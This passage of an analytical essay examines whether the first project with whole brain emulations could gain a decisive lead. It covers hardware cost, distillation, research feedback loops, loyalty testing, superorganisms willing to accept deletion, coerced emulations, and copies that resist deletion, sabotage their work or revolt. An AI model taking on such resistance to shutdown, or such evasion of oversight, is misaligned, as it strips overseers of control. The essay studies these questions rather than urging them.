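| 10^15 operations, general-purpose circuits | 15 | 2.7 million | 27,000 |
| 10^15 operations, 8-bit circuits | 0.5 | 79 million | 790,000 |

At the top of this table, a leader with 20 copies has gained a small team of very well-matched colleagues. It would have to choose their work carefully, and a rival could respond by hiring more people. At the bottom, a leader with 790,000 copies has a skilled workforce the size of a large city's, and could assign more copies to a single problem than most countries have scientists. Arguments that the first holder would overpower everyone else generally depend on a number of copies near the bottom of the table, or on the much cheaper hardware of a later decade.

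The lower rows are hard to reach, however, because Carlsmith's figure covers operations but not memory. To fit 79 million copies on 40 million chips, engineers would have to store each copy in about 40 gigabytes, roughly a ninety-thousandth of the space an unpruned emulation needs. Storing just one byte per synapse would take 170 terabytes, or about 2,100 chips, so all 40 million chips could run only about 19,000 copies. A machine could also match a brain's general abilities without being a copy of a particular person. So 10^15 operations a second is better evidence of how much computation human-level thinking needs than of how much it takes to emulate a given human.

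### Shrinking a person without losing them

The most ambitious way to close the gap is distillation, in which engineers train a small neural network to imitate a larger system, in this case the full emulation. If the brain divides neatly into regions, they could train a separate network on the recorded signals going in and out of each one, and a single emulation would quickly supply enormous amounts of data. If the regions are too interconnected for that, engineers would have to train on the emulation's speech and actions alone, which contain far less information per hour, so training would take much longer.

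A small network could probably imitate the next few seconds of someone's behaviour, but it is much less clear that it could reproduce how a person's opinions and skills change over several years. Engineers might need years of the full emulation's experience to train the network. At five times real time, one subjective year takes about ten weeks and costs about $70 million. A government could easily afford that, and could also run many copies at once to collect a wider range of experience.

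But the project couldn't speed up the most important test, which is whether a distilled copy stays loyal and competent for five years. It would need to watch the original, or something equally faithful, for five subjective years. That would take a calendar year, possibly as long as the entire head start. The leader would have to choose between deploying thousands of cheap copies it hadn't properly tested and relying on a few expensive ones while its rivals caught up. Producing the training data also raises an ethical problem, because it means putting what may be a conscious person through years of life for that purpose.

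Pruning and low-precision numbers raise a milder version of the same doubt. People who have lost large amounts of brain tissue can often still think and talk, so a pruned emulation might hold a sensible conversation. Learning seems more fragile. Benzodiazepines impair the formation of memories in people who can still hold a conversation, and rounding could disturb an emulation's learning in a similar way. A 16-bit number carries about three decimal digits, so if a synapse grows by a ten-thousandth of its strength at a time, the computer will round each change away and the synapse will never grow.

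Restarting copies from the template every few hours or days would keep such errors from building up, but would limit the copies to short jobs. The first workforce might therefore consist of a few expensive emulations that do the long research and direct many cheap, short-lived ones. Emulated engineers might find further savings.

A heavily distilled copy might also be closer to a good imitation than to an emulation. This hardly matters for routine tasks, but the owner would have less reason to trust the copy in situations its training data didn't cover, and a struggle for a decisive strategic advantage would probably produce many of those.

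## Would emulated researchers widen the lead?

The first group to emulate human brains could use emulated researchers to improve the technology. If they made the software more efficient, the same chips could run more copies, which could do more research. Whether this feedback loop would widen the lead over a rival a year behind depends on how much each year of research improves the software, how many researchers the leader can run at the start, and how much of the work they can do in parallel.

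Shulman (2008), in *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff*, argued that emulated researchers would widen the lead enormously. Hanson expected a project to start selling emulations when one costs less to run than a skilled person costs to hire. Shulman argued that by then the project would do better to run another copy of one of its own engineers than to recruit. A recruit has to learn the project's design, which the copy already knows, and a fast copy can learn a new subject sooner than the project could hire a specialist in it. The project could therefore keep adding researchers until it ran out of hardware.

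Shulman expected millions of copies of the project's best people to make far more progress than the few thousand people of mixed ability who would have brought it this far. A government could supply the hardware by handing over much of the country's server capacity. He thought it absurd to expect governments to leave a private firm alone, but a firm that escaped notice could sell music, games and books online without revealing who had made them, and spend the revenue on computing.

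His starting condition isn't met on 2026 hardware, because emulated work would cost about 40 times as much as a specialist's. At the historical rate of improvement, chips would take about 14 years to close that gap. His numbers are roughly right once it has closed. Renting all of today's AI chips for a year at $2 an hour each would cost about $700 billion, enough to pay about 1.75 million full-time specialists at $200 an hour.

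### The model

Shulman's model has three quantities:

- *s* is the stock of knowledge, counted in researcher-years spent on improving emulation design.
- *h* is the amount of hardware the project has.
- *e* is efficiency, the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run.

The number of researchers at work is h × e, so that is also how many researcher-years the project adds each year:

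ds/dt = h · e(s)

Efficiency depends on s because research improves the software. Shulman held h fixed in the short run and didn't specify e(s). A simple choice, common in economics, is a power law:

e = a · s^r

Here a is a constant and r is the number of times efficiency doubles when knowledge doubles. If r is 2, doubling the researcher-years quadruples the number of researchers per chip. *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) uses the same r for designed AI.

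Let s₀ be the knowledge at the start, and T the time the initial workforce would need to double it if efficiency never improved. Then:

- If r is below 1, s = s₀ · [1 + (1 − r)t/T]^(1/(1 − r)). Each doubling takes longer than the one before.
- If r = 1, s = s₀ · exp(t/T). Every doubling takes 0.69 T.
- If r is above 1, s = s₀ · [1 − (r − 1)t/T]^(−1/(r − 1)). Each doubling takes less time than the one before, and s becomes infinite at t = T/(r − 1).

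The last formula means that growth keeps accelerating until the project reaches a limit that the equation leaves out, not that any quantity becomes infinite.

Eth and Davidson use a toy example to show why 1 is the dividing line. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency, so after two months there are two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18 papers, four researchers need four and a half months, so progress slows even as the number of researchers grows. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, the two researchers finish in six weeks, and progress speeds up. At the dividing line, each doubling takes exactly twice as much work as the last.

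Hardware enters the solutions only through T. Ten times as much of it makes T ten times shorter, so everything happens ten times faster, but growth that was slowing still slows. This partly contradicts Shulman, who wrote that steady doubling would need "a different function for each possible value of h". With r = 1, knowledge doubles steadily whatever the value of h. His remark is correct only for a particular doubling time, since a would have to be ten times smaller to keep knowledge doubling every year with ten times the hardware. He also thought that ten times the hardware would turn steady doubling into an immediate explosion, but with this e(s) it just makes the doublings ten times as frequent. In a race the difference may hardly matter, since a tenfold speedup brings a gain that would have taken ten years within a one-year head start.

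Whether the lead widens depends on r. Suppose T is one year, and a rival with the same hardware reaches the leader's starting point a year after the leader did. If r = 0.7, the leader has 2.4 times the rival's knowledge at that point. The ratio falls to 2 a year later and to 1.5 three years after that. If r = 1, the ratio stays at 2.7. If r = 1.4, it starts at 3.6 and rises to nearly 16 within a year.

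### From 20 copies to a million

Suppose the project has accumulated 10,000 researcher-years of knowledge by the time its first emulation works. A human staff of 2,000 would double that in five years. Adding twenty emulations running at five times real time, which do the work of about 140 people, would shorten the five years by only four months. A million emulated researchers would add 10,000 researcher-years in a little under four days.

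If efficiency improves along the way, the equation also gives the time needed to make emulations ten times cheaper to run. These figures leave out the human staff, who would do nearly all the work in the smallest case.

| Emulated workforce | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 researchers (20 copies) | 400 years | 164 years | 86 years |
| 10,000 researchers (about 1,400 copies) | 5.6 years | 2.3 years | 1.2 years |
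| 1 million researchers | 20 days | 8 days | 4 days |

The middle row is roughly what a government could manage if it requisitioned the computers of the five largest owners in 2026. Even with r = 1.4, it would need more than a year. For a project with a short head start, the size of the initial workforce matters much more than whether r is above or below 1, though most of the published debate is about r.

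### Work that a million researchers can't share out

The bottom row assumes that a million people can do in a day what one person does in 2,700 years. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) argues that standard growth models make a milder form of this mistake, because they allow any rate of progress given enough researchers. His counterexample is a robot factory, which won't become twice as productive in ten minutes however many engineers join the team, because someone has to find, install and test the improvements, probably several times over.

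Emulation research involves an unusually slow kind of test. Suppose engineers find a more efficient way to store synapses and want to know whether a person still learns normally over three subjective months. At five times real time, the test takes 18 days, whether the project has 20 copies or a million. The project can test thousands of changes side by side, but a change that builds on an earlier one has to wait for the earlier result, which allows about 20 rounds a year. If the engineers need to watch for a full subjective year, they get five rounds, and doubling efficiency in each would yield a 32-fold gain over the year. In his comments on Hanson's *Emulations Go Foom*, Shulman imagined researchers running a thousand or a million times faster than people. At a thousandfold speed-up, the three-month test would take just over two hours, so how much testing slows research depends heavily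 on whether hardware that fast ever exists.

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) proves that whether growth can run away to infinity depends on the generation time, which is the time taken by one trip round the feedback loop. If every trip takes at least some minimum time, only finitely many fit into a year, and each adds a finite amount. Growth can then still be faster than exponential, but no value of r can make it reach infinity in a finite time. For emulations, the minimum comes from the limit on how fast a brain can run, and more efficient software does little to raise that limit.

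Experiments on living tissue are slower still, because adding neuroscientists doesn't make a mouse learn a maze any sooner. How much this matters depends on what the researchers are trying to fix. If they want to make a working emulation cheaper, they can experiment on the emulation itself, reading every synapse and replaying the same day with one thing changed. But if the first emulations slowly drift because their learning rules are slightly wrong, the researchers will need more measurements from living brains, and extra copies of the researchers will mostly be waiting for that data. Yudkowsky also objected that testing shortcuts on emulated people would involve torture and murder. Hanson saw nothing obviously unethical in it if the emulation had volunteered. A project that shared Yudkowsky's scruples would go more slowly.

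Experiments also compete with researchers for hardware. Testing a change on a whole emulated person takes as many chips as employing one, so a project with room for 20 copies might have ten researchers and ten test subjects. Whitfill and Wu make a similar point about designed AI in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They show that an intelligence explosion requires that thinking can substitute for experiments and that improvements outpace the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. Emulated engineers could save hardware by testing one brain region at a time, but that wouldn't show whether the person was still sane.

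Researchers also duplicate one another's work, and this crowding gets worse as their numbers grow. If research output rose only with the square root of the number of researchers, going from 2,000 people to a million would speed up progress about 22 times instead of 500. Doubling the stock of knowledge would take twelve weeks instead of four days. The square root is only an illustration, since nobody has measured crowding at anything like this scale.

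Copies of one person would probably duplicate each other's work more than different people do, because they tend to have the same ideas. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (2026), Cunningham and Shetty found a similar effect in AI agents that improve algorithms. They write that one agent may be as good as one human, but two agents are not as good as two humans, because the first has already made most of the improvements that the second would find. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He expects engineers eventually to make AI researchers more varied than human ones by training them differently. Engineers would have less freedom to vary emulations, since changing a mind too much defeats the purpose of copying it, so a leader that wanted variety would have to scan more people.

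Copies would need far less explained to them than other colleagues do, because they start with the same knowledge of the project and the same work habits. Trammell expects a large one-time gain in coordination when machines take over research, and emulations would presumably get some of it too. But copies can't merge what they learn afterwards, so they would still have to read each other's reports.

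Together, the delays suggest that a million emulated researchers would need months to do work that should take days by the simple equation. They could still finish it within a one-year head start, whereas a project with only 20 copies would gain almost nothing in that time.

### Would rivals get the same benefit?

Hanson had a different objection, which he and others debated in the comments on Shulman's post, reprinted in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. He thought Shulman had confused being rich with being good at research. A project that makes emulations cheaply can invest its profits in research, but anyone else with money can invest in research too. Yudkowsky replied that the project would be getting its researchers "wholesale instead of retail", and that this advantage would compound.

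Hanson answered that Yudkowsky was ignoring opportunity cost, which is what you give up by using something yourself. Say a copy costs $50 an hour to run and customers would pay $200 to hire it. Each hour the project uses the copy for its own research costs it the $200 it could have charged, the same as a customer pays. If using your own products at cost were such an advantage, Hanson added, firms would form huge cooperatives to do it. But conglomerates are usually less efficient than the smaller firms they could split into.

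Hanson is right if the leader rents out its emulations. Rivals can then hire the same engineers at the same price, and the leader gains only profits from being first. But Shulman was describing a leader that keeps them to itself. He answered that while only the leader knows how to make cost-effective emulations, each dollar it spends on research buys far more than a rival's dollar. The rival's $200 buys an hour of a human specialist's time, and the supply of specialists is limited. The opportunity cost of using emulations for research is also lower than Hanson's argument implies, because renting out a million engineers would drive down the price of hiring one. The last few hundred thousand might earn little more than their running costs, so the leader would give up little income by using them for research instead.

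The economist James Miller then argued that a rival with good long-term prospects could borrow as much as it liked, so the leader's higher earnings would give it no financial advantage. Shulman replied that this works only if lenders expect repayment and the government doesn't seize the firm first. Courts might be unable to enforce the debts of a borrower that had gone through an intelligence explosion, so its creditors would have to trust it to repay. That gives lenders good reason to be nervous, but about the leader at least as much as the rival. Miller was probably right that money wouldn't hold the rival back, especially if the rival was a state. But the rival would lack a working design, and until it had one it could spend its money only on people and ordinary computing.

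Shulman's argument is therefore stronger than Hanson's until the leader sells or the design leaks, and Hanson's is stronger after that. Shulman's case has weakened in one respect since 2008, though. He compared emulated engineers with human ones, but by the 2040s a rival could probably rent designed AI to do much of the same work, which would make the leader's private workforce much less of an advantage.

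### What returns have researchers measured?

No one has estimated r for emulation software, so the nearest figures come from other kinds of software. To get them, analysts compare how often efficiency has doubled with how often the total research effort has doubled, usually counting researchers or papers. Eth and Davidson collected these central estimates from work by Epoch AI:

| Software | Estimated r |
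|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming, a method of optimisation | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (AI trained by trial and error) | 1.6 |
| Solvers for Boolean satisfiability, a type of logic problem | 3.5 |

The image recognition estimate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.8 to 2.4, and the reinforcement learning figure measures savings in data, not computing. For AI software as a whole, Eth and Davidson guessed that r was between 1 and 4, after allowing for AI becoming more capable as well as more efficient. They also showed that progress can be fast even if r is below 1. If the first doubling of AI software takes a month and r is 0.7, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. That is about a 30-fold improvement in the first year, which would give a leader a large advantage over a rival a year behind.

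Computing power grew in all of these fields, so it may account for some of their progress. Ho and Whitfill, of Epoch AI, tried to correct for this in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). They estimated that computing accounts for about two-thirds of research input at a leading AI company and labour for one-third. If only labour grows, r falls to a third of its measured value, which puts all their central estimates below 1. They had little confidence in the data on either side of the calculation, and recommended experiments that give researchers different computing budgets.

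The newest estimate is the most useful one for emulation. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, separates the share of research tasks that AI can do at all from the amount of research it does per unit of computing on those tasks. Most models combine the two. Runaway progress needs both to improve quickly enough. He put the returns on efficiency, which correspond to Shulman's e(s), at 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52, and got runaway progress in 49% of his simulations. An emulated scientist could do any desk work that a human scientist can, so emulations would largely meet the condition on the share of tasks from the start. That makes runaway progress a little more likely than in Tadepalli's simulations, but he left out the possibility that experiments run short of computing power, which makes it less likely.

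*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds a second loop, in which a richer economy pays for more research. In one of its simulations, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere led to explosive growth within six years. Emulations could automate much more than 5% of other research, but six years is much longer than the lead Hanson expected.

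These figures probably overstate what emulated engineers could sustain. AI researchers can throw away a design and start again with a better one, but emulation engineers have to preserve a particular person. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could make emulations a thousand times cheaper without understanding the brain well enough to build an AI from scratch. Hanson replied that he was counting from a first version that was likely to be far too detailed. The savings in the 2026 hardware estimate partly support Hanson. In principle, they cut the requirement from as many as a million H100s to about 20,000, and none requires a theory of how people think.

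Much less improvement may be possible after that. Storing a single byte for each synapse takes about 2,100 chips, so if an emulation has to keep every synapse, engineers starting from 20,000 chips can gain less than a factor of ten. Even with r well above 1, the acceleration would end after just over three doublings. If a much cruder model needing only 15 chips would still preserve the person, there would be room for about ten doublings, or a factor of 1,300. Hanson expected easy gains at first and hard ones later. The best guess for r seems to follow the same pattern, above 1 while engineers are removing unneeded detail and well below 1 once further cuts begin to damage the person.

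## Why might copies of one loyal person outcompete other workers?

A project can get more work out of its chips by making the software more efficient, and also by choosing whom to run on them and for how long. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) argues that the biggest gains would go to superorganisms, groups of emulations whose members accept deletion for the group's sake. Shulman expected them to make up most of the emulation population in an unregulated market. The paper is seven pages long, with no model and little data. If it is right, the first project with emulations could have a workforce more productive and more trustworthy than any a rival could hire.

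### Copying a worker at her best hour

People get tired and bored, and they sleep. An operator could save an emulation's state regularly, find the moment when it worked best, and start a new copy from that moment for each short task, deleting the copy when it finished.

Suppose an ordinary emulation works eight hours of each subjective day and needs the other 16 for sleep and rest, which also use the chips. If its output over those eight hours averages 75% of its peak, it does the equivalent of six peak hours of work a day. Chips that run only copies at their peak can be used for work all 24 hours, minus the time each copy spends reading its instructions.

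| Reading time in each one-hour copy | Peak hours of work per day | Gain over the ordinary emulation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 4 times |
| 10 minutes | 20 | 3.3 times |
| 30 minutes | 12 | 2 times |
| 45 minutes | 6 | none |

The 75% is a guess, but the results fit Shulman's estimate that the method might multiply productivity severalfold on tasks of under an hour. For longer jobs, he suggested having one copy learn the background and then saving its state, so that later copies would start with that knowledge. Reloading the chips also takes time. At five times real time, a copy would finish an hour's work in 12 minutes, so one minute of reloading after each copy would waste about 8% of the chips' capacity.

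On 2026 hardware, where each subjective hour costs about $8,000, an hour of peak work would cost $9,600 with ten minutes of reading, compared with $32,000 from the ordinary emulation. A human specialist would still be far cheaper. The saving also comes only once, because copies that already start fresh can't be made any fresher.

Like Shulman, Hanson expects workers to make short-lived copies of themselves. In his 2016 book *The Age of Em*, according to Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, these "spurs" may run for only a couple of subjective hours and end when the task is done. Hanson and Shulman disagree about whether workers need unusual values to accept this.

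### Training a thousand copies and keeping the best

Shulman thought better training would matter more than peak copying, because its gains accumulate. A trainer could give many copies of one person different courses, test them all, use the best performer as the template for the next round, and delete the rest. Since the copies start out identical, any difference in their results must come from the course or from chance, whereas human pupils' results also reflect differences between the pupils themselves.

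The benefit of selecting the best-trained copy grows slowly with the number of copies. If the results of different courses follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5% of productivity, the best of 20 copies will on average be about 9% better than the mean, the best of 1,000 about 16%, and the best of a million about 24%. A project with 1,000 copies would need half of the world's AI chips in 2026, but one with 20 would get more than half the gain. Ten rounds at 9% would more than double productivity, and would take about six months if the copies took three-month courses at five times real time. Real gains would be smaller, since some winners would just be lucky and later rounds would probably find less to improve.

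Trainers could also alter the software to imitate drugs, brain surgery or genetic changes. Shulman expected most of these experiments to leave the emulation impaired or mentally ill, but a few to make it more productive. Some improvements would work only on the person they were developed for, which would favour a group that kept working with the same person over one that hired many different people.

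### Checking a template's loyalty

A saved state includes the person's loyalties as well as her skills. Shulman proposed putting copies through psychological tests and staged situations, observing their software directly, and keeping a template that passed. Operators would then replace each working copy with a fresh one before experience could change its values.

Staged tests of loyalty would be much more informative with copies than with ordinary people. A copy offered a bribe wouldn't know whether the offer was real, and the tester could repeat the scene from the same saved state with small changes. If a thousand copies refused, the tester could be about 95% confident that fewer than three in a thousand would accept in that kind of scene. But the result wouldn't show much about how copies would act in situations nobody thought to stage. Copies also share their weaknesses, so an argument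 that persuaded one copy to be disloyal would probably persuade the rest, whereas someone who corrupts one human guard still has to deal with the others. Examining a copy's brain directly is less promising for now, because nobody knows how to read a person's loyalties from the state of her neurons.

Frequent resets would prevent drift, but they would also erase what the copy had learned. If a researcher needs two weeks to get back into a problem from her notes, resetting her every month would take up almost half her working time, while resetting her every year would take up only about 4%. The emulations directing the work would therefore have to run the longest without a reset, and a change in their loyalties would do the most damage. Resets could keep a large junior staff reliable, but the leader would need another way to check on the senior emulations.

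The leading project also has to choose someone to copy who is loyal to it. If her first loyalty is to her own copies, they would be a very united workforce and might well bargain with the project.

### Holding back on copies

A group that develops a better worker has to limit the number of copies it makes of her if it wants to profit. Suppose that running a copy costs $50 an hour, that engineering sells for $200 an hour when it is scarce, and that the price falls steadily to $50 as the number of copies approaches a million. With a million copies, the group makes no profit. With half a million, the price is $125 and the profit is $37.5 million an hour, which can pay for more training experiments. But any member who secretly made one more copy could earn $75 an hour above its running costs, and if enough members did so, the profit would disappear.

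Software companies use patents and copyright to stop unauthorized copying. Shulman expected enforcement to be difficult for brain emulations, because labour is a much larger share of business costs than software, so the incentive to pirate emulated workers would be enormous. Members of a superorganism would refrain from such piracy even without legal enforcement.

Shared restraint would help a firm that rented copies out to customers. A first holder that kept all its emulations on its own machines would need it much less, because it could itself decide how many copies to start.

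### Why anyone would accept deletion

The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that what matters in survival is psychological connections, such as memories and intentions, and chains of them over time, not whether the future person is strictly the same individual. Someone who agrees might see deleting an hour-old copy as losing an hour's memories, as long as another copy from the same save carried on. Shulman notes that in 1994 Hanson compared such a deletion to waking with no memory of a night's carousing.

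Other people might accept deletion even if they don't think they would survive it. Shulman suggests that a soldier who would die for her country once might do so a hundred million times if other copies could take up her projects and commitments. A consequentialist, who judges actions by their results, might accept deletion to make room for an emulation that could do more good. Even a selfish person would have a reason to make her copies care about each other. If she cares equally about two future copies, she will generally want each to care about the other as much as about itself.

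As evidence that such views aren't rare, Shulman cited a 2009 survey of philosophers by PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical work. It asked whether a person would survive a teletransporter that destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere from new matter. According to Christ and Pop Culture, 36.2% accepted or leaned towards survival, 31.1% towards death, and 32.7% gave other answers. When PhilPapers repeated the question in 2020, 35.2% chose survival, 40.1% death and 24.8% something else. The results aren't fully comparable, because the 2020 survey covered many more departments and its percentages leave out people who skipped the question or didn't know the issue, while the 2009 percentages count them as "other". Among those who chose a side, the share for survival fell from 54% to 47%.

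Respondents to the 2020 survey also considered replacing a person's brain with a digital emulation. Only 27.5% chose survival, while 54.2% chose death. This question is closer to the decision a volunteer for scanning would face, but neither question covers a short-lived copy whose last hour nobody will remember. Both questions also measure what philosophers think, which may be a poor guide to what a frightened person would do.

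A project wouldn't need most people to believe that they would survive being uploaded. About 280 philosophers accepted or leaned towards that view, and in principle one suitable person is enough, since the rest of the workforce can be copies of her. Shulman expected projects to look for some combination of productivity, views about identity, and values. They could also test how a candidate's copies behaved in their last few minutes, when a belief they had accepted in the abstract might no longer reassure them.

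Consent wouldn't settle the ethical question. Shulman and Bostrom (2020) point out in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that such copies would be psychologically mature and able to live for a very long time, but would usually die almost immediately. If dying young is unfair when others live long lives, the copies might have an especially strong claim to resources that would extend their lives.

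### Would the market select for superorganisms?

Shulman's evolutionary argument starts from Hanson's prediction that people will keep making copies until an emulation earns little more than its hardware costs. Suppose an ordinary emulation earns $10 an hour and its hardware rents for the same amount. A superorganism that gets 20% more work from the same hardware earns $12, so it can pay $11 in rent and still make a profit. The ordinary emulations can't pay that much, so they lose their machines. The change would take longer if owners could expand only by reinvesting their earnings. A superorganism that started with 1% of the hardware and grew 20% relative to its competitors in each round would need about 25 rounds to reach half.

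Arbel (2026) makes a similar argument about companies run by AI agents. Agents that control a company's resources have a strong incentive to share them only with agents that have the same goals, so selection should favour companies with coherent aims. But these companies have human owners and are subject to the law, so they are less independent than Shulman's superorganisms.

The argument holds if there is an open market for hardware, wages are close to the cost of that hardware, and nobody can easily copy the superorganism's methods. A country could restrict such groups, but Shulman thought it might fall behind countries that didn't. During a head start, the first holder faces no emulated competitors and could create a superorganism by choice, without needing selection to produce one. The market argument applies later, when several groups have emulations, and bears on whether an early leader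 would still be ahead.

### Hanson's reply

Hanson responded to the paper in 2011 with *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on his blog, *Overcoming Bias*. He did not object to the idea of short-lived copies but doubted that the benefits of shared values would outweigh the drawbacks.

His best objection concerns innovation. If a project restores every worker from one central template, it has to put what they learn in different jobs back into that template, and there may be no way to merge two minds that have learned different things. The copy that is best on average may be worse at every job than that job's specialist. Shulman's intermediate saves partly solve this, because a project could keep one template for chip design and another for logistics, both descended from the same tested person. But it would then have to test each branch separately, and the branches would slowly become different people.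 The objection is strong for research but weak for work that divides into short, similar tasks.

Hanson also doubted that testing and selection could make workers much more loyal. Evolution and culture have long shaped people to fit into loyal teams, so a mind closer to the "borg" ideal would probably be worse at something else, such as thinking flexibly. This worry is reasonable when it comes to altering minds, but less convincing when it comes to choosing among existing ones, since some able people would already die for a cause.

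Ordinary institutions might provide most of the same gains more cheaply. An emulation could agree to its terms before it was created, including its starting resources and that its life would end when it could no longer pay for hardware. Hanson noted that farmers have long faced starvation if their land didn't produce enough. Emulations would need property rights anyway to protect them from theft or enslavement by copies of other people, and applying those rights among copies of the same person would add little cost.

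Contracts are least reliable when a copy is about to end, because it has no future income or reputation to protect. It could sabotage its work or help an outsider. The operator can switch it off without its consent, but that power doesn't ensure honest work. Checking the results may be enough for routine design work, but a worker who wants the project to succeed would be much more valuable for guarding a template or writing security software.

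Finally, Hanson saw no reason for superorganisms to grow to the size of the world. Winning organisms and organisations usually share values closely on a small scale and much less on a large one, as a team is more united than a nation. If sharing values became more worthwhile, groups would get somewhat larger, but they might stop at whatever size suited a particular kind of training. The comparison with human organisations is imperfect, since a nation can't restore its citizens from a saved state. But a group of very similar workers could grow very large within one occupation without tending to take over others, and Shulman gives no reason why it would have to.

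### Clans

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson describes a looser group, the "clan", which Computational Complexity (2016) defines as all the emulations descended from a particular human. Members share a past and much of their character but can have different jobs and separate interests. Reason reports that Hanson expects emulated society to be more conformist and communal than ours, partly because most of an emulation's companions would be near-copies of itself or members of other long-established clans.

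In a discussion on Overcoming Bias, Hanson explained that a clan would contract with each member to pay for her training and marketing in return for a share of her wages. She could make a copy to fill a new job only if the job paid enough to cover that share. This rule would keep wages a little above the cost of hardware and pay for the next round of training, while clans without such contracts would go bankrupt.

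Commenters thought that clan members would cheat. A copy facing deletion would rather accept a wage below the clan's minimum, and a single defector could start making cheaper copies of itself. One commenter didn't see what a copy could lose by breaking the contract if the alternative was death. Hanson replied that the contracts would be enforced. A clan could repossess hardware it owned, but it would have much more trouble with a copy that had escaped to somebody else's machines.

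Another commenter described a case in which a superorganism should beat a clan. A new technology arrives, and the most efficient way for the group to learn it is to train one member, switch off all the others and make new copies of the trained one. Members who share control and still want to live will vote against this, but a superorganism would agree at once. Hanson maintained that clans are the best case for member control because their members are so alike, but that similarity doesn't help much when the plan is to delete nearly all of them. The superorganism's advantage would therefore be greatest when skills go out of date quickly.

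### Would owners simply use force?

The economist Bryan Caplan, a critic of *The Age of Em*, doubted that owners would need an emulation's agreement. He argued on the blog Econlib in June 2016 that owners would copy the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics with hardly any personal life, and could motivate them with pain. He gave the example of Stalin's nuclear scientists, who he thought were powerfully motivated by the fear of execution if they failed to produce a bomb in time.

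A month later Caplan explained his reasoning in more detail. Most people wouldn't regard emulations as human, so the law wouldn't protect them. Humans would at first choose which brains to copy and the conditions the copies woke up in. Apart from morality and law, a self-interested owner's only reason not to use slavery is that the owner doesn't know how much a worker can do, and copying would largely solve that problem. The owner could make a few dozen copies, give them life-or-death incentives to excel, and then punish any later copy that did worse. The emulations would be unlikely to rebel because they would have been bred for docility. Caplan also doubted that they would be conscious, which is why he could call this a great outcome.

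In a post reprinted by Econlib, Hanson replied that the slaves of Stalinist Russia and Nazi Germany weren't known for their productivity. In *The Future of Slavery*, he distinguished full control, backed by the threat of pain, from arrangements in which a slave keeps some discretion and income or works off a debt. Full control suits rowing a galley or picking cotton. Complex jobs require motivation, and workers in them could easily do hidden damage, so he expected debt or partial control to work better. He also found that docility goes with being neurotic, which makes people less productive in most jobs. His historical survey is weaker than this reasoning. Bradley Hansen, in *Robin Hanson on Slavery* (2016), called some of the survey's statements simply wrong.

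Performance tests also work best when tasks are similar. An owner can measure how many forms a clerk can process in an hour, but not how long an unsolved problem in chip design should take. Running two copies on the same problem might not help, because if one had a reason to work slowly, the other probably would too.

In a comment on Caplan's post, Peter McCluskey added that very fast emulations would be hard to supervise. If a human checked on them once a day, they might go three or four subjective years between inspections. On 2026 hardware, which might run them at five times real time, they would go only five subjective days. Supervision would therefore be much easier in the early years than McCluskey feared, at least while there were few enough copies to inspect.

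Finding the first people to scan is another obstacle to slavery. Hanson pointed out in *Caplan Debate Status* that early scans would destroy the brain, so the people scanned must either expect decent treatment or be killed against their will. A government might deceive volunteers or use prisoners, but it would then be giving copies of someone with good reason to hate it access to its most valuable secrets. Coercion could produce a lot of routine labour, and Caplan is probably right that weak legal protection would tempt owners to use it. A project could use both coerced and willing workers, but Shulman's willing workers would be much safer for secret work, where an owner can't easily detect sabotage.

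### What if the copies refuse to go?

In *"Evicting" Brain Emulations* (2008), an earlier contribution to the debate with Hanson and Yudkowsky, Shulman imagined millions of copies of a programmer named Alice running on Google's servers. A new programming language replaces the one the Alices know, and copies of someone named Bob do the same work more cheaply. The Alices know that Google will soon delete them all. They could comply, or they could use politics or violence to get the money to stay alive, perhaps with help from other emulations that expect to be deleted next. Shulman argued that numbers, ability and access to weapons often matter more in such a conflict than legal ownership, and that owners would probably lose their property unless they could reliably make emulations obey.

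Hanson replied that people with ordinary personalities had accepted mass slavery, starvation and the killing of the unproductive elderly in many poor societies, most of which weren't totalitarian. He also suggested precautions. Owners could fit hardware with a device that disabled it when repossession was due, and could introduce new versions slowly so that fewer copies faced eviction at once. They could keep copies that would become obsolete together on separate machines, and train each clan in several trades so that it could survive losing one of them. They could choose emulations that had never revolted, even in simulated revolts. They could also make other copies of Alice the owners, so that any Alice would be shut down by another Alice.

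As a last resort, owners could guarantee each copy a retirement in a virtual world, run slowly to reduce the cost. This would still be expensive on 2026 hardware, because a brain's state takes up the same amount of fast memory however slowly the emulation runs. Retirement would become cheap only if owners could keep most of the state in slower storage.

In his June post, Caplan wrote that if each generation of emulations had a 0.5% chance of expropriating humanity, and emulations lived through millennia in one human year, the risk would be around 40% a year. That implies about a hundred generations a year. If emulations ran at five times human speed, only a fifth of a 25-year generation would pass each year, and the same 0.5% chance per generation would give an annual risk of about 0.1%. Caplan didn't expect a revolt, because he thought owners would select for docility. After he and Hanson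 debated in October 2016, Hanson clarified in an Econlib comment that he put the chance of emulations exterminating humanity within a year of their creation at 30% at most. Neither figure comes from data, but Hanson's ceiling is surprisingly high given that he expected ordinary contracts to keep the peace.

Shulman thought Hanson's precautions might well work, but argued that if owners could get whole lineages to accept deletion, a government could use the same methods to build an obedient population and take over the world. He asked Hanson how likely a secret, Stalin-like project with a six-month lead would be to succeed. Hanson gave no probability, but replied that repossessing hardware and checking work histories were nowhere near enough to create a totalitarian world. Shulman said he had a detailed model of how it would happen, but that explaining it would take several more posts.

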